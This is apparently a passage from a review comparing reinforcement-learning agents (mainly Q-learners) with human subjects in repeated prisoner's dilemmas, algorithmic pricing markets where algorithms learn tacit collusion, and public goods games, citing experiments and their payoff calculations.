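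Grim trigger has the lower threshold, but Geng and colleagues found that it becomes unstable when γ is large and ε is small. This is probably because a very patient learner stuck in mutual defection benefits from continuing to offer cooperation, in case its partner explores at the same moment. Win-stay lose-shift remains stable. In 100 simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, learners whose initial estimates favoured defection in every state consistently moved to win-stay lose-shift.

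Always-defect is also stable, so stability alone does not explain that move. Geng and colleagues attribute it to sampling noise. Each update averages over a limited batch of experiences, and chance differences between batches can push learners out of one equilibrium into another. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a one-shot Stag Hunt, where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, learners with smaller batches left mutual defection sooner.

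*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which two Q-learners cooperated most when they gave future rewards a lot of weight (high γ) and each new round changed little of what they had already learned (low α). These learners also used win-stay lose-shift. Learners with a low γ and a low α still cooperated at a moderate level.

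The same conditions apply to actor–critic learners, which are policy-gradient learners that also estimate values. Cooperation is therefore just as stable for them as for Q-learners, but the two families differ in how often they reach it. Some of this difference may also come from the games that researchers chose. Foerster and colleagues' experiment and McAvoy and colleagues' 100,000 pairs used b = 2 and c = 1, so c/(b − c) is 1 and win-stay lose-shift is unstable at every discount factor below 1. Q-learners might have done no better in that game. But the payoffs cannot explain all of the difference, because Lerer and Peysakhovich's policy-gradient learners failed to cooperate robustly in a game where win-stay lose-shift could have sustained cooperation whenever the temptation w was below 1.95.

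### Cooperation that comes from too little exploration

Q-learners sometimes cooperate even when they have no memory and defection is always the better choice. Geng and colleagues explain how this happens between two learners with identical starting estimates. Both cooperate while their estimates favor it. If defection comes to look better, both switch to it, earn nothing, and lower their estimates of its value until cooperation looks better again. They therefore judge defection mainly by what it earns when both defect. A learner finds out what defection earns against a cooperator only when one of them explores and the other does not.

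This pattern persists only if

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on ε is about 0.42. By the researchers' formula, learners prefer to cooperate about 97 percent of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 67 percent at ε = 0.4. Above the limit, they defect on each other often enough to learn that it pays, and only mutual defection remains. Below it, they need optimistic starting values to reach cooperation. Geng and colleagues call this cooperation a pseudo-equilibrium because either learner would earn more by defecting.

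Twenty years earlier, Waltman and Kaymak had reported a related effect in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* (2006). Their memoryless learners have α = 1, so each estimate is the last payoff from that action. They rarely explore, and the worse an action looks, the less likely they are to try it. Such learners end up cooperating if R − P > 2(P − S) and defecting if the inequality is reversed. This is because mutual cooperation breaks up when one learner tries an action that looks worse by R − P, while mutual defection breaks up only when both try cooperation at once, which looks worse to each of them by P − S. In the donation game, they end up cooperating if b is more than three times c.

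Q-learners can keep cooperating even when cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a learner that has almost stopped exploring can hold on to a wrong estimate for a very long time. The argument against such cooperation assumes that once both learners have stopped changing, each faces a fixed environment and must have found its best reply.

Learners that cooperate at a high rate after training may have policies that make defection unprofitable, or they may not have learned that defection pays. To tell which, an experimenter has to freeze one learner's policy and measure what the other could earn by defecting. The distinction matters most in pricing, where economists and competition authorities want to know whether algorithms punish price cuts.

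### High prices as cooperation

Firms that sell the same product face a social dilemma. They all earn more if they all charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. Cooperation among the sellers harms buyers, and economists call it tacit collusion when the sellers cooperate without communicating.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that Q-learners can learn to collude on prices. Their algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts harshly enough to make them unprofitable. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, adds that prices fell as the number of firms grew, and that remembering more than one past round did not help the algorithms. Calvano and colleagues started each algorithm with estimates equal to the profits it would earn against rivals that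 price at random. This resembles the optimistic start that leads Q-learners to abandon always-defect, although other starting values gave similar outcomes.

Werner built a simpler market in which both people and Q-learners could play. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 4. Sellers have no costs, choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 and split the customers if they tie for the lowest price. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1, and a price of 4 maximises joint profit. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.95, which the algorithms also use as their discount factor.

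With two firms, each earns 120 a round at a price of 4 and 30 at a price of 1. A firm that undercuts to 3 takes the whole market and earns 180. One round of punishment at a price of 1 is enough to make undercutting unprofitable, because the two rounds are then worth 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5, compared with 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234 for keeping the price at 4.

With three firms, one round of punishment is not enough to deter undercutting. Each firm earns 80 at the high price and 20 at the low one, while undercutting still brings 180. A round of undercutting followed by a round of punishment is worth 199, compared with 156 for two rounds of collusion. Three firms therefore need a longer punishment, which is harder to learn.

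### People and Q-learners in the same markets

Werner simulated 10 million markets of each size, covering 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. For the main comparison he used the settings that produced the best algorithm, judged by its profits and by how often it was playing a best reply to its rivals. He also recruited 313 participants, who played three repeated games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds with different partners each time. The market price is the lowest price on offer, and the table gives its average.

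| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learners after training | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Pairs of Q-learners captured about 99 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, while pairs of people captured about 38 percent in their first game and 61 percent in their third. In markets with three firms, Q-learners set higher prices than people in the first two games, but the difference had disappeared by the third. These rankings did not change when Werner had other participants play six games instead of three.

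The algorithms mostly backed their high prices with punishment, which made undercutting unprofitable in 81.4 percent of the two-firm simulations and 62.7 percent of the three-firm simulations. Werner classed the learned strategy as "myopic" in 38 percent of the three-firm simulations, meaning that the algorithms held a high price without having learned to respond to a cut. These algorithms are similar to memoryless learners that cooperate because they have explored too little.

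Win-stay lose-shift was again the most common recognisable strategy among pairs. In its market form, a firm charges 4 if all firms charged 4 or all charged 1 in the last round, and charges 1 otherwise. About 39 percent of the two-firm algorithms learned some version of it at the chosen settings, as did all of the 100 best performers. None learned grim trigger, and none learned tit-for-tat, which fits the finding that tit-for-tat is not a fixed point.

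The results for two firms hold across a wide range of settings. The three-firm results depend more on the settings, since 53 percent of the algorithms across all settings learned to charge the competitive price. Werner compared people with algorithms at settings chosen for success, so the tie between them in three-firm markets may overstate how well the algorithms do.

Werner also put people into markets with the best algorithm, which no longer learned. Two of these algorithms colluded almost perfectly with each other, but markets with one person and one algorithm averaged 2.61 over all three games, which was not significantly different from the 2.48 for two people.

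By the last game, an estimated 61 percent of the people facing one algorithm cooperated with it throughout. Another 29 percent exploited it by undercutting to 3 when it charged 4, joining it at 1 so that it would go back to 4, and repeating the cycle. With two firms, this strategy earns an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from steady collusion. With one person and two algorithms, it earns 100 a round instead of 80, but still only 29 percent used it.

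Prices were lowest, at 1.32, when two people shared a market with one algorithm. Prices averaged 1.86 in markets of three people. The algorithm returns to a high price only after all three firms have charged 1 or all have charged 4, and the two people seldom managed to coordinate on either price.

### Letting people choose the algorithm

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let some participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm, a choice nobody had in Werner's markets. The study used Werner's two-firm market and win-stay lose-shift algorithm, and its 300 participants played five repeated games. A third of them set their own prices. Another third could hand all pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game. The rest could choose to receive its recommendations, which they could override. Everyone practised against the algorithm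 first, and those who could use it saw how much it had earned in Werner's experiment.

Between 45 and 86 percent of people used the algorithm, depending on the game and the arrangement, and more did so when they could override it. In the first game, the option to delegate raised the average price from 2.52 to about 3.2. By the fifth game, people without an algorithm had learned to collude at 3.12, while prices averaged only about 2.7 where people could delegate and about 2.2 where they could take advice.

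When both sides delegated, the price was always 4 and each firm earned 120 a round, but after the first game this happened in only about a quarter of the markets. When just one side delegated, that side earned 57 on average and the other earned 95. Delegating was still the better choice on average, because two people who both kept control earned only 50 each. Participants could easily have concluded otherwise from their own results, since 59 percent of those who delegated against a person in the first game earned less than the average for two people who both kept control.

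Much of the damage came from the cycle of undercutting and resetting, which appeared in 44 of the 127 markets where only one side had delegated. Those who delegated earned 21 a round when their rival used the cycle and 90 when their rival did not. Compared with colluding, running the cycle perfectly costs a person 15 a round and the other player 105. The participants had practised against the algorithm and knew its record, so Normann and colleagues doubt that they misunderstood it. They conclude that many people were willing to pay to come out ahead of their opponent, which a Q-learner trained only on its own profit has no incentive to do.

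Advice failed for a different reason, which is that people did not always follow it. The algorithm recommends a price of 1 after any deviation and recommends 4 again only once both firms have charged 1. People advised to charge 1 set a higher price between 32 and 43 percent of the time. This prolonged the punishment, which lasted 1.9 rounds on average and 3.1 when only one firm was taking advice.

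### How much depends on the long training

Q-learners need a very large number of rounds to learn these strategies. With six prices, Werner's algorithms have 216 estimates to learn when there are two firms and 1,296 when there are three, compared with 8 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the two-firm markets reported above, exploration declined so slowly that the algorithms were still exploring half the time after 69 million rounds, which would take more than 130 years if firms changed their prices every minute.

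Critics have therefore argued that such collusion is unlikely in practice. Their argument is strong for algorithms that learn from scratch in a live market, and Werner agrees that Q-learning is usually too slow for that. But a firm could train its algorithm in a simulated market first, and each of Werner's simulations took only seconds. Cooperation also doesn't always take millions of rounds. The deep Q-network that started from random play needed about 6,000 iterations in the prisoner's dilemma, so part of the delay comes from the larger table and the slow exploration schedule.

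A policy trained in simulation may also fail against a rival it did not train with. In three-firm markets, many of the best algorithms learned punishments longer than one round, and 81 percent of these strategies appeared only once in the simulations because they depended on the particular rivals. When Werner matched pairs of these algorithms with a person, prices were lower than with the simpler win-stay lose-shift strategy, even though the person could not gain by exploiting them. The near-perfect collusion between two Q-learners is therefore evidence mainly about firms whose algorithms trained together or learned the same strategy. Competitors could end up with such algorithms by buying software from the same supplier, which Normann and colleagues note they often do.

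The closest parallel outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Werner cites a study of local markets with two stations, where profit margins rose only after both had adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers could not see which algorithms the stations used, so it is unknown whether any of the algorithms learned to collude as Q-learners do.

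## People in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Q-learners in the same treatments

Whether people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on its payoffs and expected length. In some versions, experienced players cooperate in the first round of nearly every game, while in others they have almost stopped cooperating within an hour. Q-learners respond to the same features, but most need conditions more favourable to cooperation than people do.

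### What people learn from playing many games

Dal Bó and Fréchette recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University for their 2011 experiment. A player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 25 if both players defected and 12 for cooperating alone. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48 points, and the continuation probability δ was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games in about 50 minutes, all in one of the six treatments (combinations of R and δ). Games lasted two rounds on average at δ = 1/2 and 4.4 rounds at δ = 3/4.

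The table shows the percentage of first rounds in which students cooperated, across all the games they played. First rounds are the easiest to compare because every game has one and the partner has not yet done anything to react to.

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 1/2** | 9.8 | 18.7 | 39.0 |
| **δ = 3/4** | 25.6 | 61.1 | 85.1 |

Students cooperated more when the reward R was higher and when the game was likely to last longer (a higher δ). In the first game, 34 percent cooperated at R = 32 and 57 percent at R = 48, regardless of δ. The effect of δ appeared only as students gained experience.

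With δ = 1/2 and R = 32, no cooperative equilibrium exists, because grim trigger requires δ to be at least (50 − 32)/(50 − 25) = 0.72. Students in this treatment learned to defect. First-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5 percent in games that began between rounds 111 and 120. The later rate is similar to the rate at which people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

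Cooperation is an equilibrium in the other five treatments, but students did not learn to cooperate in all of them. In two (δ = 1/2 with R = 40, and δ = 3/4 with R = 32), first-round cooperation fell from 31 to 22 percent over the same period. In the remaining three it rose from 47 to 71 percent, although three of the nine groups cooperated less in their last game than in their first. The treatment with δ = 3/4 and R = 48 was the only one in which every group reached a high level of cooperation.

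### How much trust cooperation requires

The equilibrium condition assumes that a player is certain the partner will play grim trigger. Students facing a stranger could not be certain, so Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated how likely the partner must be to cooperate for cooperating to be worth trying.

Suppose a player has to choose between grim trigger and always-defect, and believes that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and always-defect otherwise. With δ = 3/4 and R = 48, the expected totals are as follows:

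- Grim trigger against grim trigger earns 48 in every round, or 48/(1 − 3/4) = 192.
- Always-defect against grim trigger earns 50 once and 25 in every later round, or 50 + 75 = 125.
- Grim trigger against always-defect earns 12 once and 25 in every later round, or 12 + 75 = 87.
- Always-defect against always-defect earns 25 in every round, or 100.

Choosing grim trigger therefore gains 67 points if the partner plays it too and loses 13 if the partner always defects. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, it is the better choice when 67p > 13(1 − p), or when p is above 13/80 (about 0.16). In this treatment, a one-in-five chance is therefore enough. Always-defect is better for beliefs from 0 to 0.16, and this range is called its basin of attraction.

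Lowering R to 32 cuts the gain from 67 points to 3 and leaves the loss at 13. The player now needs p to be above 13/16, or about 0.81. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a player who expects a quarter of strangers to defect should defect as well. The same calculation gives the size of the basin in each treatment:

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 1/2** | 1 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
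| **δ = 3/4** | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Cooperation rose with experience in exactly the three treatments where the basin is smaller than one half. Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" when the basin is this small, meaning that grim trigger does better than always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Across all six treatments, students cooperated less where the basin was larger, except that they cooperated slightly more at a basin of 0.81 than at 0.72.

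The equilibrium condition predicts cooperation less well than basin size does, even when it is treated as a matter of degree and measured by how far δ exceeds the minimum for a cooperative equilibrium. This margin is 0.42 with δ = 1/2 and R = 48, and 0.35 with δ = 3/4 and R = 40. By this measure, cooperation should have been higher in the first treatment, but 39 percent of students cooperated there, compared with 61 percent in the second. The basin sizes, 0.38 and 0.27, rank the two treatments correctly.

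The basin predicts better because it includes the loss from cooperating alone, which the equilibrium condition omits. In one experiment by other researchers, this loss was eight times the gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. δ was 3/4, above the 1/2 threshold for cooperation to be an equilibrium. But the basin was 0.8 by the formula, and hardly anyone cooperated.

Students also seem to have revised their beliefs as they played. In every treatment, those whose last partner had opened with cooperation were more likely to open the next game by cooperating, even though they usually faced a different partner. If the basin is small, a few cooperative partners are enough to keep a player cooperating. If it is large, one or two bad experiences can make defection the sensible choice, and each player who switches to defection gives the next partner a bad experience. Chance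 pairings early on could therefore lead some groups in a treatment towards cooperation and others towards defection.

### The wider evidence

For their later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 32 treatments, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. About three quarters of the subjects came from studies that one or both of them co-wrote, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

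By the fifteenth game, 17 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 53 percent did where it was. The rates were 20 percent where cooperation was not risk-dominant and 63 percent where it was. At that stage, the size of the basin affected behaviour only if it was below one half. Above that, people cooperated about as little as they do in a single game. A small basin did not guarantee cooperation, since most subjects defected in some of the risk-dominant treatments.

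The pooled data also explain why early researchers doubted that repetition mattered much. Their subjects played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, and people cooperate more in long games and less in short ones as they gain experience. Using the payoffs from one of these early experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a subject's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth.

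### The strategies people use

A player's choices alone are not enough to identify their strategy, since two players who cooperate throughout might both be following grim trigger or might both cooperate whatever the other does. Dal Bó and Fréchette's method starts from a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each subject follows one of them with occasional mistakes. It then finds the mix of strategies that makes the observed choices most likely.

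In the late games of the 2011 experiment, always-defect and tit-for-tat together accounted for about 80 percent of the data. The estimated share of always-defect was 92 percent with δ = 1/2 and R = 32, and zero with δ = 3/4 and R = 48.

The survey lists such estimates for 17 treatments. Always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together make up more than half of the strategies in 15 of them, and at least 70 percent in 11. For six of the treatments, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects to specify a complete plan of play. With δ = 3/4 and R = 48, grim trigger accounted for 35 percent of the choices, tit-for-tat for 30 percent and always-defect for 12 percent. Few people in any treatment cooperated unconditionally, and win-stay lose-shift, the strategy many Q-learners arrive at, was never common.

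### Strategy or kindness?

People might cooperate because they expect it to raise their own payoff, or because they care about the other player. The difference matters when comparing people with learning agents, because an agent that sees only its own reward could in principle learn to cooperate for the first reason but not the second.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand tested for the second motive in a 2014 study that the survey summarizes. They measured altruism with a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much of a sum of money to give another. The amount people gave was unrelated to how much they cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when cooperation was an equilibrium, but more generous people cooperated more when it was not. Neither altruism nor inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal outcomes) helped explain which strategies people chose. When asked about their motives,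 most subjects said they mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long run.

People may not report their motives accurately, and a dictator game may be a poor measure of how someone treats a partner over many rounds. An experiment by Reuben and Suetens (2012), also in the survey, avoids both problems. Their subjects could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. They cooperated less if it was, even though the partner was the same, and few returned a partner's cooperation in a last round. They therefore cooperated mostly for gains in later rounds, the motive that the theory of repeated games assumes.

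Kindness may still account for some of the cooperation in games where cooperating is unprofitable. Researchers have had little success predicting who cooperates in the other games. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust effect of risk aversion, patience, gender, intelligence or economics training. Yet people do differ in some lasting way, since subjects in the pooled data who cooperated in the first round of their first game were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of later games, after controlling for treatment and experience.

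### Playing against a program

Replacing the partner with a computer removes concern for the partner more directly. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, each played 24 repeated games against a program. The students knew that the program followed grim trigger and saw its next move on the screen before choosing their own, so they did not have to guess its behaviour.

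A student earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, and 120 for defecting while the other player cooperated. Cooperating in every round is therefore best if δ is above (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 1/2, and defecting in every round is best if δ is below it. Each student played four games at each of six values of δ. Two of these values were above one half (0.67 and 0.7), and the other four ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.

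Students opened 9.5 percent of games with cooperation at δ = 0.1 and 76 percent at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues note that they responded much more strongly to δ than the survey data imply for pairs of people. The study had no comparison group with human partners, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, this shows that people can cooperate at high rates without any concern for the other player. It also suggests that doubt about the partner is one reason people respond less to δ when they play each other.

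The students also made many mistakes. They opened 48 percent of games with cooperation, when the best policy was to do so in 33 percent. Just over half of them cooperated at least once after defecting, which only loses points because grim trigger keeps defecting after its opponent's first defection. A quarter did this in three or more games. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to time their defection for the last round. The chance of another round was always the same, so no round was better for this than any other.

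Only two of the 100 students followed the best policy throughout. Sixteen earned less than they would have by making the same choice in every round of every game. Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning earned more and seldom cooperated after defecting, but they tried more often to guess which round would be the last.

Some of the cooperation that people show in unfavourable games, such as those with a low δ, probably comes from confusion rather than generosity, since students also cooperated too much with a program. The program's strategy is fixed, so a Q-learner with enough practice should find the policy that 98 of the students missed.

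### Q-learners and people in twelve treatments

Most studies of learning agents have no human comparison, or use one from a different game. Kasberger and colleagues compared people and Q-learners in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. They kept the payoffs from the 2011 experiment and extended δ to 0.9 and 0.95, which gave twelve treatments. They took the human data for eight of these from earlier experiments. For the other four, with R at 40 or 48 and δ at 0.9 or 0.95, they ran new sessions in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, where students played up to 15 repeated games.

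In each treatment, 1,000 pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round were trained, and their cooperation was then measured over 1,000 rounds. The main setting allowed so little exploration that random moves alone would test each of a learner's eight estimates about 20 times during training. A second setting raised this to about 1,000 times.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices over all rounds. The rows run from the least to the most favourable treatment, as measured by the basin of attraction of always-defect.

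| δ | R | Basin | People | Q-learners, little exploration | Q-learners, much exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.22 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.09 | 80 | 39 | 20 |
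| 0.9 | 48 | 0.06 | 89 | 66 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88 | 60 | 91 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners with little exploration in all twelve treatments, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, the gap was 41 points but not significant. Pairs of Q-learners varied widely in that treatment, and the human data came from only six groups. Kasberger and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration with memories of one, two and three rounds. In every case, people cooperated 20 to 50 points more than the algorithms, averaged over the twelve treatments.

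The gap is small in the first three rows, where both people and Q-learners mostly defect. It would be smaller still if the human figures left out the early games. In the least favourable treatment people cooperated in 8 percent of rounds overall, but by the end of their sessions the New York students had almost stopped cooperating in the first round of a game. People in these treatments cooperate more at first, out of goodwill or confusion, but then learn to defect much as the Q-learners do, and the difference between the two largely disappears.

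People and Q-learners differ most in the middle of the table. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, people cooperated in 60 percent of rounds and Q-learners in less than 1 percent. For cooperation to be worthwhile there, a player needs to believe that just over a quarter of partners will cooperate, and more than a third of the New York students cooperated in the first round of their first game in this treatment. A Q-learner's untrained partner does not provide a similar basis for cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people's lifelong practice with other people helps explain the gap. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

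### Where the algorithms catch up

In the last two rows, the Q-learners that explored a lot cooperated slightly more than people. Both differences are statistically significant, but the human averages include games in which people were still learning. In these two treatments, people cooperated in just under 70 percent of rounds in their first game and in 93 percent in their last. Experienced people therefore cooperated more than the algorithms at R = 40 and about as much at R = 48.

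Algorithms with a two-round memory and much exploration did better, cooperating in 97 to 100 percent of rounds in the three treatments most favourable to cooperation. Experienced people playing their last game cooperated in 93 to 99 percent of rounds in the same treatments.

More exploration lowered cooperation in most of the other treatments. At δ = 0.95 and R = 32, it fell from 38 to 8 percent, and 92 percent of the algorithms learned always-defect. Kasberger and colleagues find this surprising because they describe win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium in that treatment, but with their payoffs it is not one. A player who defects once against win-stay lose-shift earns 50 and then 25, for a discounted total of 50 + 0.95 × 25 = 73.75. Cooperating in both rounds earns 32 + 0.95 × 32 = 62.4. At R = 32, no δ is high enough to make win-stay lose-shift an equilibrium, whereas at R = 40 any δ above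 2/3 is enough. Learners that explore a lot have more chances to discover that defecting against it earns more, which may be why cooperation fell at R = 32.

### Different ways of cooperating

People and Q-learners use different strategies even where their cooperation rates are close. In the four treatments with new human data, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and close variants made up 83 to 95 percent of the strategies people used. The researchers found no one playing win-stay lose-shift.

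With little exploration, the most common strategy among Q-learners at R = 48 and a high δ was lose-shift, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift. Two players who follow it cooperate only every other round. Its share grew from 56 to 64 percent as δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which is why the algorithms' cooperation rate fell from 66 to 60 percent even though the game had become more favourable to cooperation.

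Lose-shift is easy to exploit. A partner who always defects against it alternates between earning 50 and 25, while one who matches its moves alternates between 48 and 25. Q-learners that explore little can miss this 2-point advantage. With more exploration, lose-shift became less common, and win-stay lose-shift replaced it as the leading strategy in the favourable treatments.

Part of the difference in strategies comes from how the researchers paired the players. People met a new partner in every game, while each Q-learner kept the same partner throughout training. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also trained Q-learners in groups of ten, with a new random partner for each repeated game. Lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48.

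Making the procedure more like the one used with people therefore widened the gap between Q-learners and people. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may have contributed. But a Q-learner that meets many partners cannot settle into a routine with any one of them, whereas people learned to cooperate in this situation.

### Which failures are peculiar to agents

The human results give a standard for judging other experiments with learning agents. An agent that defects when the basin of attraction of always defecting is large behaves like experienced people. An agent's failure to cooperate is evidence about its learning method only if people cooperate in a comparable game.

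The policy-gradient learners of Foerster and colleagues fail by this standard. With their payoffs and discount factor, cooperating against grim trigger yields −25 in total and defecting yields −48, so cooperating gains 23 points. Cooperating first with a partner who always defects loses 1 point. The basin is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04, as small as in the treatments where people cooperated in more than 80 percent of rounds.

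One experiment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, by Duffy and Ochs (2009), used the same game as the agents played, with payoffs on a different scale. δ was 0.9, which was slightly less favourable to cooperation than the agents' conditions. By their seventh game, about 70 percent of the 102 subjects opened with cooperation, whereas the agents ended up defecting almost all the time.

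## Public goods games with and without punishment

People with experience of a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate in most rounds if its payoffs and expected length favour cooperation. In a public goods game, a social dilemma for a whole group, people's contributions usually fall from round to round, as a selfish learning agent's would. Contributions often stay steady if players can pay to punish one another. Many people punish free riders unprompted, but learning agents seldom do so unless their designers give them a reason to.

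### The standard game

Four players each receive 20 points and decide, without seeing the others' choices, how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes c points therefore earns 20 − c + 0.4C, where C is the total in the pot.

| Contributions | Each full contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
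|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes 0 | 24 | 44 |
| One contributes 20, three contribute 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

A player who contributes a point loses 0.6 points on net, and the other three players gain 1.2 between them. In a single round, a player who cares only about points should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. If the end of the game were uncertain, grim trigger could sustain full contributions whenever the continuation probability was at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 1/2. But experimenters usually announce the number of rounds, so selfish and fully rational players would free ride from the start.

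Retaliation also works less well in a group. A player who stops contributing in response to one free rider lowers the earnings of all three other players, and those who were still contributing may then stop too.

### Why contributions fall

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 public goods games without punishment or communication, with 17,940 participants in total. On average, players contributed 49 percent of their points in the first round, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points per round after that.

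The best-known explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tested this in 2001 by asking subjects how much they would contribute for each average amount that the others might contribute. Because subjects answer for every case, their answers do not depend on what they expect the others to do. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half of the subjects in this design contribute more when the others do. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), puts the share of conditional cooperators at 61 percent and that of free riders at 19 percent.

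Contributions can fall among conditional cooperators even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose three players in a group of four each contribute the average of what the other three members gave in the last round, and the fourth player never contributes. If the three matchers start at 12 points, they each contribute 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6. Contributions in real groups also fall, but more slowly. Even without a free rider, contributions would fall if every player gave slightly less than the others had.

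### Are people learning from their payoffs?

The rival explanation is that many players start out confused about the payoffs and contribute less as they learn that contributing loses them points. On this account, people in public goods games resemble independent learners, which adjust their behaviour to their own rewards. An article on PsyPost describes a learning rule of this kind, in which players keep changing their contributions in the same direction if their earnings rose and reverse direction if their earnings fell. This rule helped explain people's decisions in three versions of the game, but a rule based on the other players' earnings did not.

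Burton-Chellew and West derived a test from the fact that payoffs are a noisy signal. A player's earnings depend partly on that player's contribution and partly on what the others put in, and learning is easier when the first part is larger. Let m be the return per point and N the size of the group. Contributing everything costs a player 1 − m for each point of the endowment, while the others can add up to m(N − 1). The player's influence over the range of possible payoffs is therefore

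i = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

This is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third, in the standard game and 0.12 with twelve players. People who learn from payoffs should therefore stop contributing sooner in small groups and when the return is low, and they did so across the 237 games. Players who only match each other's contributions have no reason to respond to N or m in this way. The researchers also tried several models in which players care about fairness or the benefit to the group, and none fitted as well.

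They then put 216 people into public goods games without telling them so. Participants could put coins into a "black box", which returned coins according to a fixed rule plus an element of "chance" that was really the other players' contributions. Where influence was 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. Where it was 11 or 12 percent, contributions ended just above 50 percent. Concern for others cannot explain the fall, because the participants did not know that anyone else was affected. They were in a similar position to a learning agent that is never told there are other players.

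In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) kept the standard game and its instructions but varied what players saw after each of nine rounds. The 616 participants played in groups of four and saw their own earnings, the others' contributions, both or neither. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among those who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only the others' contributions.

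Contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster in the group that saw both contributions and earnings than in the group that saw only contributions. A player who understands the game can work out the earnings from the contributions, so showing the earnings as well should make no difference.

Other results from the experiment also suggest that participants were confused. Before the main game, they played one round with computers that chose at random, and 82 percent of them contributed something, although no other person could benefit. The average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment. Only a quarter of participants correctly answered that a player who wants to earn the most in a single round can ignore what the others contribute. When asked about their motives, 54 percent chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28 percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

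Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that seeing the others' contributions had little or no effect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Contributions fell by 1.9 percentage points per round among players who saw the others' contributions and by about 1.0 among those who saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups played without information, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

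### The case for social preferences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and found that they contributed significantly more with humans than with computers. The mix of behavioural types also differed. If confusion explained contributions, people who understood the game should have treated human and computer partners alike. In earlier studies without this training, about half of the subjects had looked like conditional cooperators even when their partners were computers.

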